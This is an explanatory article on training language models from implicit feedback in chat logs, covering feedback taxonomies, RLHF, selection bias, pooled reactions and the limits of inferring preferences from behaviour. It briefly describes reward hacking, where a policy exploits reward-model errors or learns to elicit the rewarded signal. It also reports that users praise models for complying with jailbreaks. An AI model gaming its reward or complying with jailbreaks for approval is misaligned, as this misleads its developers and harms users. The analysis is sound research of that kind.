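# Learning what users want from implicit feedback in dialogue, and why the reward is hard to specify

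## What implicit feedback is and how it becomes a reward

Implicit feedback is evidence about a response's quality that comes from a user's ordinary behaviour rather than from a requested rating. In conversations with an AI assistant, it includes the user's next message, a thank-you, a complaint, a rephrased question and the point at which the user stops writing. Companies and researchers use it to train language models. None of this behaviour is a direct statement of what the user wanted, so they have to interpret it, and the model learns to pursue their interpretation.

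A user asks an assistant for help with an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The assistant writes a polite four-paragraph draft. The user's follow-up, meaning the next message after a response, is "make it shorter".

The user may have wanted a short email all along, in which case the draft was a poor answer and training should make drafts like it less likely. But people also edit good drafts. If the user likes the content and now wants to trim it, the draft was useful, and training against it would penalise that help. The user may also have decided on a shorter email only after seeing four paragraphs and realising that the landlord will read the message on a phone. No first draft could have met a wish the user did not yet have, and a model that learned to shorten everyone's emails would apply one person's afterthought to everyone else.

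Real logs contain such cases. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Their scheme classifies the message as a correction, although the recipe met the original request. They had a language model judge whether each piece of negative feedback held a lesson for all future users with the same question. The model found such a lesson in 47.9% of the cases, and a human annotator who checked 165 of its verdicts marked 86.1% as correct. By that measure, roughly half of the apparent complaints give no reason to change the response for other users.

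### Ratings, reactions and follow-ups

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback by purpose. Feedback is explicit when someone acts in order to give it, such as by rating a response from one to five or choosing between two responses, and implicit when it is a side effect of an action with another aim. By this definition, "make it shorter" is implicit feedback, because the user wants a shorter email and isn't trying to teach the model.

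Optional one-tap reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, fall between explicit and implicit feedback. They look explicit because the user presses a button meant to express approval, but nobody asked for the rating, and people also have other reasons to press the button. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta observed that users often put a heart on a message to end a conversation warmly. They class hearts as implicit, whereas Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, class thumbs as explicit.

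Researchers also disagree about whether written remarks count as implicit feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, called "thank you!" and "that's wrong" explicit cues. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adopted their categories but called the same kinds of message implicit feedback. Anyone comparing percentages between papers therefore has to check what each team counted.

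Many methods use only the polarity of feedback, meaning whether it is positive or negative, and ignore its content. Liu and colleagues treat a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative because they take it as a sign that the first response fell short. Under the same rule, "make it shorter" would be negative, and a method that kept only the polarity would lose the information that the user wanted a shorter response.

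### Training on paid comparisons

A policy is the model under training, treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Given the boiler request, it assigns some probability to the four-paragraph draft, some to a three-sentence version, and the rest to other responses. Training shifts these probabilities to raise a number called the reward. The designer of a chess program can define the reward as one point for a win and none for a loss, but nobody has a formula for a good email to a landlord.

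Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round this by learning the reward from people's judgements. The best-known early account of RLHF for a general-purpose assistant is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, on which the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3, and then ranked different responses to the same prompt. The team used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much the contractors would like a response. This prediction served as the reward, and the team adjusted the policy to favour responses that scored highly. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers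 inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model makes mistakes, especially on responses unlike those in its training data, and optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual safeguard, a KL penalty: a cost for moving the policy's response probabilities away from those of a starting model, often the fine-tuned model from which this stage of training began. For a prompt x and a response y, training then maximises the average of

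r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the learned reward, π the policy, π_ref the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. The KL term averages, over the responses that the policy produces, the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Suppose the starting model gave a particular draft a probability of one in a thousand and the policy now gives it one in ten. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the draft carries a cost of 0.46 to set against its reward. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model, but it leaves the errors in place. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose.

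### What changes when users replace annotators

A developer can keep the same process and replace the contractors' rankings with users' behaviour, but the evidence is then structured differently. An annotator compares several responses to one prompt. The person and the request stay fixed, so a preference points to a difference between the responses. A user normally sees only one response. If one response gets a thank-you and another gets silence, the user, the task and the time of day may differ as well as the text. Kaufmann and colleagues point out more generally that a comparison provides its own reference point, while a judgement of a single item has none and so relies heavily on the person to judge consistently.

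Annotators also work from written instructions, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Users have no such instructions and apply their own standards. Han and colleagues see this as an advantage of learning from users. RLHF assumes that annotators represent the people who use the product, and they argue that this assumption fails once a model serves the general public. Ouyang and colleagues had already acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. An annotator ranking emails to a landlord also doesn't have the same stake in the result as a user who needs a boiler repaired.

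Users' behaviour is still only a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they really want. Han and colleagues likewise treat heart reactions as practical stand-ins for satisfaction. A contractor's ranking is also a proxy, but the contractor at least gives it in answer to a question.

### From one log to the next

The process runs from log to signal, label, reward, optimisation and deployment, which produces a new log. People make a consequential choice at every step.

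The log is a developer's store of past conversations, which researchers call logged dialogue. Someone has to decide what to record besides the text. In an experiment with paid, consenting participants, Chang and colleagues recorded mouse positions and webcam estimates of gaze about every tenth of a second. Most chat logs don't include this kind of data, and later steps cannot recover data that was never recorded.

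Next, the developer picks a signal, the behaviour that will count as evidence. Han and colleagues list several candidates: thumbs, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the follow-up, and whether the user comes back the next day. They chose hearts because they were plentiful, had a clear meaning and correlated with users staying on, but they admit that choosing a signal "often begins with 'vibes'".

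The label turns the signal into a value, a step that *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey and conceptual framework, calls translation. Translation can be trivial for a rating button, since the press is already the value. Implicit feedback needs an intermediate model to interpret it, and the framework's simple example is a sentiment classifier that outputs −1, 0 or +1. Given "make it shorter", such a classifier might well return 0, because the words are neutral in tone. A rule that treats every request for a change as a complaint would return −1, while one that treats continued conversation as a sign of interest would return +1. All three are defensible ways to process a log, but they would train the policy differently.

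Each of these rules depends on a behaviour model, an assumption about how a user's wants and beliefs produce the behaviour in the log. More data may not reveal which assumption is right. Identifiability is the technical term for whether even unlimited data could single out one answer.

The labels cover only responses that users have seen, so a reward model predicts the label for each new response the policy produces. The designers decide how much of the earlier conversation the reward model uses and how much weight its score gets relative to other rewards, such as one for safety. Some methods, including the one in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026), skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the follow-up. This still requires assuming that the follow-up shows how the earlier response should have been different.

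During optimisation, someone sets β and decides when to stop training. A low β lets the policy gain more reward but also makes it more likely to exploit the reward model's errors. Before deployment, someone decides which version to release and on what evidence. If the test is whether users produce more of the signal that served as the reward, a policy that has learned to elicit that signal will pass.

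Conversations with the new version then produce a new log. Suppose this version writes brief emails, and "make it shorter" almost disappears from the log. Users may now be getting what they want, or those who liked long drafts may have started typing "add more detail" or left. The developer has to interpret the change before training on it, and faces the same ambiguity as before with a different assistant and perhaps different users.

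A system has a human in the loop when a person's judgement feeds back into its operation or training. In Kaufmann and colleagues' account of RLHF, this person defines the objective and refines it during training. OpenAI's contractors knew that their rankings were training data, but a user who types "make it shorter" usually does not know that the message is a signal. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) draws the same distinction, describing people who give implicit feedback as carrying out their own task and not necessarily aware that a system uses their behaviour as an assessment.

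A general notice does little to change this. OpenAI told visitors to its Playground, a web page for trying out models, that their data could help to train later ones. Users can't learn from such a notice which message will be treated as feedback, or whether it will count for or against the response. A user who knew might have written "good, but make it shorter". Since users have no say in this, the people who chose the signal and the label largely decide what the model should aim for.

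### Why developers want this data

Kleine Buening and colleagues say that multi-turn conversations are among the most abundant data that language models produce, but that developers typically discard them. Comparisons, by contrast, are expensive, and Lambert estimates that serious data collection costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as relatively small. Under such a contract, the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality.

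Developers could ask users for ratings instead, but Liu and colleagues point out that such requests can disrupt the conversation. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or down, and earlier evidence that frequent requests lower satisfaction.

Comparisons also become outdated. According to Lambert, they work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, so a new model requires buying new comparisons. A deployed assistant's log stays current because it keeps collecting users' follow-ups to the current model. Researchers without a product lack this advantage. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for instance, trained small open models on public conversations in which the responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

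The practice is older than chatbots. Around 2000, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* described ELVIS, a system that let people access their email by phone and learned from its calls which dialogue strategy to use. The method needed a score for how well each finished call had gone. Search engines had far more data on user behaviour, in the form of clicks. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, called click data cheap and plentiful but warned that users favour results near the top of the list, relevant or not. *Query Chains*, from the same period, therefore questions whether a click shows that a page is relevant, and favours relative judgements that one page suits a query better than another. Chat assistants offer few links to click, so researchers turned to the conversation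 itself. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, trained chatbots on cues such as sentiment and laughter because they considered manual rating "unnatural and cumbersome". InstructGPT then drew attention to comparisons made by paid labellers. Since 2023, the spread of chatbots has given researchers large public collections of conversations, such as the million in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where they can look for unrequested feedback.

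## What users leave in the log, and which users leave it

A chat log always contains the users' messages, so most research on implicit feedback begins by sorting follow-ups into types. Liu and colleagues adopted a scheme that Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has one type of positive feedback, praise, and four negative types: rephrasing, correction, complaint without correction, and request for clarification. The table gives an invented example of each from the conversation about the broken boiler, with the scheme's reading and another possible reading.

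| Type | Invented follow-up | Reading under the scheme | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | The draft was good. | The user is leaving politely and will write the email without help. |
| Rephrasing | The first request again, in slightly different words | The draft missed the point. | The user wants a second version to choose from. |
| Correction | "No, it broke on Tuesday, not Monday." | The assistant got the day wrong. | The user typed the wrong day in the first message. |
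| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong", after an explanation of who pays for repairs | The explanation was wrong. | The explanation was right, and the user had hoped for a different answer. |
| Request for clarification | "Does the landlord have to reply within a week?" | The response left something out. | The response was clear and led to a new question. |

In the second reading of each of the four negative rows, the response was not at fault. A method that keeps only the polarity of the feedback would still train against that response.

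Don-Yehiya and colleagues chose these types because an annotator can recognise them in the text without much interpretation. Praise is the easiest to recognise because it usually shows in single words such as "great" or "ty". It is harder to tell a request for clarification from a new question. In one conversation, a user asked how the assistant worked, got a short explanation, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model that searched for feedback labelled this a request for clarification. The researchers had read it as a new request, but they could see why it might point to a gap in the explanation. They define a request for clarification as asking for information that the response should have included, but the example in their instructions to the model is "Are you sure?", which expresses doubt.

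Other schemes would sort the same messages differently. Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) describe a two-class classifier in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*. A message counts as negative if it tries to fix a failed response and positive if it moves on, because they take moving on as a sign that the user's goal was met. The question about the landlord's deadline would probably count in the response's favour here and against it under the five-type scheme. The taxonomy in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) records whether a follow-up extends the earlier task, retries or revises it, asks for a variant, or makes a new request. It does not class any of these as positive or negative.

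A separate label for variants is useful because people sometimes ask again out of enjoyment. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from users who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their conversations. One user had more than 30 similar conversations over several days about a story in which a news editor travels back to the 1990s, and changed a few details each time. Gupta and colleagues accept that some people who do this are dissatisfied with the story, but argue that many enjoy reading endless versions of it. A developer who treated every repeated request as a failed attempt would count dozens of complaints from this user.

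### How much feedback there is, and how well it can be found

Don-Yehiya and colleagues read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They excluded those that were offensive or not in English and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. These contained 101 cases of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without correction and 9 expressions of praise. They then used a language model to search the whole collection and found about 174,000 cases, with roughly 15 negative ones for each positive one. They explain this imbalance by saying that a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanking the model has little practical use.

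The 174,000 figure is rough. In the conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched ones the researchers had marked. At that rate, more than half of the collection would be passages that a human annotator would not have marked. The model was better at telling praise from negative feedback, and never confused the two.

Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, and later dropped one with a faulty label. The table shows how many user messages contained feedback at each point in the conversation.

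| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative. The rates are higher than they would be for users in general, partly because the LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Long conversations are also a biased sample, since a user who gets a good answer straight away has no reason to send a fifth message. If 85 of 86 late messages count as feedback, the label barely helps distinguish good late responses from bad ones.

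Two of the researchers separately labelled about 54 of the conversations and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for the exact type. These values show substantial agreement about the kind of message the user wrote, but people agree much less about whether the user got what they came for. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) had two people judge whether conversations had completed the user's task, and their kappa was only 0.25. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' prompts, let annotators choose "Cannot Judge" if they had not settled on the user's satisfaction within about three minutes, an option the five-type scheme lacks.

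Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o-mini could do the labelling. Given whole conversations and examples of feedback, it chose the right label out of six (the five types and "no feedback") for 49% of the follow-ups, compared with 22% using Don-Yehiya and colleagues' instructions. When it only had to decide whether a message contained any feedback, it found 36% of the messages that did, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. Its accuracy on this simpler question was 42%, lower than on the six labels. Merging the six labels into two could not have lowered accuracy, so the figures probably come from separate runs.

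GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may well do better. They would still have to guess in cases like those in the first table, where the words fit both readings.

### What users praise

Praise may not be the safest signal in the log, even though it is easy to recognise and clearly positive. Liu and colleagues found that, in both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. They took 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random from each collection, and scored them with the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector.

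When the researchers read some of these conversations, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. Many of the users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying to jailbreak the model, that is, to get it to produce something its developers had trained it to refuse. They complimented the model on one harmful answer to encourage another. A developer who rewarded every response that earned praise would therefore reward the model for complying with jailbreak attempts.

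Praise seems to have meant different things in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people test and compare models, the prompts that led to praise scored lowest on a rubric for prompt quality that includes specificity and complexity. Such prompts scored highest in WildChat, where users mostly brought everyday tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildChat users who gave praise were thanking the model for handling a demanding request well.

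The difference in toxicity was small, and the researchers found the praise with their error-prone detector. The result is good evidence that users praise models for improper compliance, but it is not a reliable measure of how often they do so. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of the responses in every group.

### Faults and personal tastes

A genuine complaint can reflect only the preferences of the person who made it, as with the user who wanted the pasta recipe to be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that such feedback could still help personalise the assistant for that user.

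Their filter, the language model that kept 47.9% of the negative feedback, had instructions to keep feedback that identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or a crucial omission, since fixing any of these would improve the answer for anyone, and to reject feedback that is purely subjective or depends on the user's own circumstances. The model has to read the earlier conversation because the same words can belong in either group. For example, "it should be vegan" points out a mistake if the user had asked for a vegan recipe and got one with parmesan.

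The filter classifies each message separately, so it can't detect a preference that many users share. The instructions give "Make it shorter" as an example of purely subjective feedback, which is reasonable for one user and one email. But if eight in ten people who ask for an email to a landlord then ask for a shorter one, the first drafts are too long for most people, and a developer would want to know. The filter would reject all of these messages as a matter of taste. To tell a common preference from an unusual one, the developer has to count how many different users express it, and for which requests.

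### Mouse movements and gaze

Some user behaviour, such as mouse movement and gaze, isn't recorded in the text of a conversation. To find out what it could add, Chang and colleagues recorded it for 59 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and built a dataset called IFLLM that covers 1,336 questions. The workers chose topics they wanted to know more about, asked at least three questions on each, and read answers from models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For 695 of the questions, they saw two answers side by side and marked the one they preferred, which let the researchers test whether movement could predict the choice.

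Reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers rarely contained obvious errors and the workers did not know the topics well, so the text was little help in predicting which answer they would choose. A random forest, a simpler type of model, reached 64% using features such as how far and how long the worker had read. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data.

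Reading time is ambiguous too. People tend to finish an answer they like, but they may also read slowly because they are confused. Workers had to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer whatever they thought of it. They also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Some read steadily to the end, others went back and forth, and a few barely read the answer.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results out of ten. Training on text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions that used mouse but not gaze data raised it by 0.35. The predictor that best matched people's choices used both mouse and gaze data, but training on its predictions raised the average by only 0.19, apparently because it had picked up noise from the webcams.

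The method is also limited in practice because it can score a response only after a person has read it, whereas an ordinary reward model can score one that nobody has seen. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Users who leave no feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user sent only one message, which left about 334,000 of the original million. The removed conversations, roughly two thirds of the collection, contain no follow-up to interpret. These users may have got what they needed, given up or been interrupted. Someone who copies an email the assistant drafted and sends it may leave the same log as someone who closes the window in annoyance.

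A product that records more than text can at least see the copying. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying to show why a developer should not treat silence as dislike. They write the observed signal as

Y = Y\* × T

where Y\* is 1 if the user likes the response and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on a response they like. A copy appears in the log only when both are 1. The other three combinations all look the same: a user who likes the response but doesn't copy it, one who would have copied a better response, and one who dislikes it and wouldn't have copied anything. T also depends on the type of conversation. People often copy a useful factual answer, but they rarely copy part of a casual chat, however much they enjoy it. A reward model that counts silence as dislike would therefore learn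 to mark down casual chat.

Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely each of the three explanations is for each silent case, and trains the reward model on these estimates. They tested it on three collections of rated responses by hiding the ratings and simulating users who sometimes failed to act. On one of them, UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated silence as dislike accounted for about 15% of the variation in the true ratings, while ImplicitRM accounted for 52%. However, the simulated users copied only responses they approved of, which is not always true of real users. The proof that the method is unbiased also requires its estimates of the three probabilities to be correct, and the copy rate alone can't show whether they are. The rate would be 10% if everyone liked the response and one in ten copied it, or if one in ten liked it and all of them copied it.

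Feedback is further distorted when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. Suppose 10,000 users each get one answer, and 6,250 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied press thumbs-down, the developer receives 125 thumbs-up and 375 thumbs-down. Only 25% of the ratings are positive, although 62.5% of users are satisfied.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, ran a larger simulation of this kind. They treated GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback as the truth, by which 62% of responses were satisfactory, and made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely as satisfied users to give feedback. Only 26% of the resulting feedback was positive. For each topic, a developer knows how many users gave feedback and how many of them were positive, but has three unknowns: the true satisfaction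 rate and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback. The statistical corrections they tried without outside information missed the true satisfaction rate by 22 to 33 percentage points.

The researchers got within 8 points by adding rough assumptions about how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. Even then, plausible values ranged from 38% to 72%. They suggest that a developer could take these assumptions from the feedback channel. But a count of thumbs-down depends on both how many users are dissatisfied and how readily they respond, so a developer who knows only the count could easily get the assumptions wrong.

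### Heavy users

Most users appear in a log only briefly, and a few account for a disproportionate share of the conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counted more than 2.6 million users in a recent version of WildChat, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. A sample of 300 of the most active users, about 0.01% of all users, had about 125,000 conversations between them, or 2.7% of all conversations.

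Heavy users can also dominate a type of request. Gupta and colleagues found that more than a third of the conversations they studied involved fiction, and that power users accounted for much of that fiction. A developer who trained on the full log would therefore learn a lot about the tastes of its most active story writers.

Heavy users also use assistants differently from other people. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Those who were active on more days wrote more complex messages, brought more professional tasks, and seemed to get their tasks done more often. Future heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations, so practice doesn't explain most of the difference. The researchers also found that WildChat's users resembled the most active Copilot users, and warn that tools built from WildChat may not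 suit the average person.

Emotional conversations are concentrated among a few people too. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotional engagement in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most of them rarely or never triggered the classifiers, but a small number did in more than half of their conversations. If these users also gave more reactions than others, they would strongly influence how warmly the model learned to speak.

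### Pooling reactions from different users

Suppose an assistant answers in either a warm or a plain style, and users can put a heart on any answer. A tenth of the users like warmth and use hearts fairly freely, giving them to 0.8% of warm answers and 0.2% of plain ones. The remaining users prefer plain answers but hardly ever use the button. They give hearts to 0.02% of warm answers and 0.04% of plain ones. If everyone uses the assistant equally often and sees both styles equally, the overall rates are:

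warm: 0.1 × 0.8% + 0.9 × 0.02% = 0.098%

plain: 0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 0.04% = 0.056%

Warm answers get 1.75 times as many hearts as plain ones, even though 90% of users prefer plain answers. Out of a million warm answers, 980 get a heart, and 800 of those hearts come from the tenth of users who like warmth. A bigger log would only make the estimates of the two overall rates more precise. If each group kept giving hearts at its current rates, warm answers would get more hearts whenever the users who like warmth made up more than about 3.2% of the total. If this tenth were heavy users who had half of all conversations, 0.41% of warm answers and 0.12% of plain ones would get hearts.

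This result might be defensible if the minority cared far more about style than everyone else did. But they may just press the button out of habit, and the totals can't show which is true.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for missing information like this, which affects people's feedback but is not part of the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is the user's group. The reward model receives only a prompt and a response, so it has to give each response a single score for both groups.

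Their main theorem is about comparisons rather than reactions. They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way on choices between pairs of responses, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. When there are only two options, the one most people prefer wins. If the users in the example had to choose between a warm and a plain answer, 90% would choose the plain one. A model trained on their comparisons would therefore learn to be plain, while a model trained on their hearts would learn to be warm.

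With more than two options, the response that most people like best can lose under Borda count. Suppose 60% of users rank plain answers first, warm ones second and jokey ones third, while the other 40% rank warm first, jokey second and plain third. Plain beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 0.6. Warm beats plain in 40% of comparisons and jokey in all of them, so its average is 0.7. The reward model would score warm answers highest, although most users prefer plain ones.

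Following the majority can also do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1 to each, and worth +20 to each of the other 20%, the average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so including it does more good than harm. But four out of five comparisons go against it, so the model learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to determine which response has the higher average benefit.

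Hidden context can also be the standard people use to judge a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without indicating which was which. Given a safe and a harmful response to the same jailbreak prompt, the model scored the harmful one higher 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4% of the time. Users who give hearts probably apply an even wider range of standards.

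A developer who can identify users could compare how often each person gives hearts to warm and to plain answers, and then count each person once. In the example, this would show that 90% of users prefer plain answers, but it would take a lot of data from each person, because a typical user in that group gives a heart to one in 2,500 plain answers and one in 5,000 warm ones. Most people in WildChat had only one conversation.

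## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a user wants

Suppose a developer logged one person's conversations for years to avoid the differences between users. The log would record what the person typed, copied and ignored, but not how much each outcome was worth to them, which is their reward. From this behaviour alone, the developer must infer both the reward and the behaviour model that connects it to what the person did. Researchers call inferring a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour.

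### The noisily rational user

Much of this research assumes that people are noisily rational: they tend to choose what is best for them, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. This is the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret many kinds of behaviour, from spoken instructions to switching off a robot. In a simplified form, the probability that a person chooses option c is

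P(c) = exp(κ · r(c)) / Σ exp(κ · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set C of things the person could have done, so the probabilities add up to 1. The reward r(c) is the value to the person of what follows from choosing c. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in reward into ratios between probabilities. κ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Most papers write κ as β, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

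The user with the four-paragraph email can either ask the assistant for a shorter version or trim the draft by hand. Suppose asking is worth 2 to this user and trimming is worth 1. When κ is 1, the user asks with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. When κ is 0, the user chooses at random, and when κ is 5, the user asks more than 99% of the time.

The developer has to run this calculation backwards. If the user asks 73% of the time, asking must be better by 1 if κ is 1, or by 10 if κ is 0.1. The developer can't tell from the log whether the user has a mild preference and chooses carefully or has a strong one and chooses carelessly.

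A reward can fit the log perfectly and still be wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers the same problem in economics, gives a trivial example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With κ at 1, the formula then returns exactly those probabilities. But people also do things for the sake of what comes later. A user may answer the assistant's questions about the boiler only because the answers will improve the email. Under this reward, the user values answering questions for its own sake, so an assistant trained on it might ask more questions than the email needs.

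### One log, two rankings

Suppose that users leave after response 1 in 70% of cases and after response 2 in 50%, and the developer wants to know which response satisfied more people. Let s be the share of users who are satisfied, a the rate at which satisfied users leave, and d the rate at which dissatisfied users leave. Then

leaving rate = s · a + (1 − s) · d

The developer observes only the left-hand side. Two opposite assumptions about a and d fit it equally well:

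| Assumption | Satisfied with response 1 | Satisfied with response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users leave at 80%, dissatisfied users at 40% | 75% | 25% |
| Satisfied users leave at 40%, dissatisfied users at 80% | 25% | 75% |

The observed 70% fits both the first assumption (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%) and the second (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 80%). Either could be true, because people leave both when they have what they came for and when they give up. A developer who rewarded response 1 would be right under the first assumption, but under the second would train the model to drive people away.

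Satisfaction cannot be identified from leaving rates alone, however much data the developer collects. With a billion conversations, the developer would know the two leaving rates almost exactly, but both rows of the table would still fit. Testing more responses doesn't help either, because two responses give two measurements and four unknowns, and each further response adds one measurement and one unknown.

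Statisticians call this problem label swapping. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) explains that in a model with hidden groups, swapping the groups' names does not change the distribution of the data. This usually doesn't matter to statisticians, because they want to know what the groups are like and can name them afterwards. But a developer who has found two groups of users needs to know which one is satisfied in order to specify the reward.

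The table also relies on a and d being the same after both responses. If response 2 ends with an offer to draft a follow-up letter, satisfied users may stay to accept it. If half of satisfied users and half of dissatisfied users leave after that response, any share of satisfied users from 0 to 100% would fit the log.

### Why simple explanations are not enough

The leaving example allows only two states of mind and one action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer from knowing exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. They call the behaviour model a planner, a rule that takes a reward and returns behaviour. Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner returns that behaviour when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that returns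 the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

Seeing the person act in enough different environments resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because the observer already knows everything the person would do. This ambiguity can also lead an AI system to follow a policy with high regret, which is the gap between what the policy achieves under the true reward and what the best policy would have achieved. Using an earlier result, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the system follows, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour would give that policy at least half of the greatest possible regret.

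Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore test whether Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, would rescue the inference. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any can be. Applied to the user who types "make it shorter", they are:

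- The user wants nothing at all, and the planner simply lists what the user does.
- The user wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, typing "make it shorter" included, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The user wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each of the three explanations needs only that program and a few extra lines. Measuring complexity by computing time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out these three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other unreasonable explanations to pass the test.

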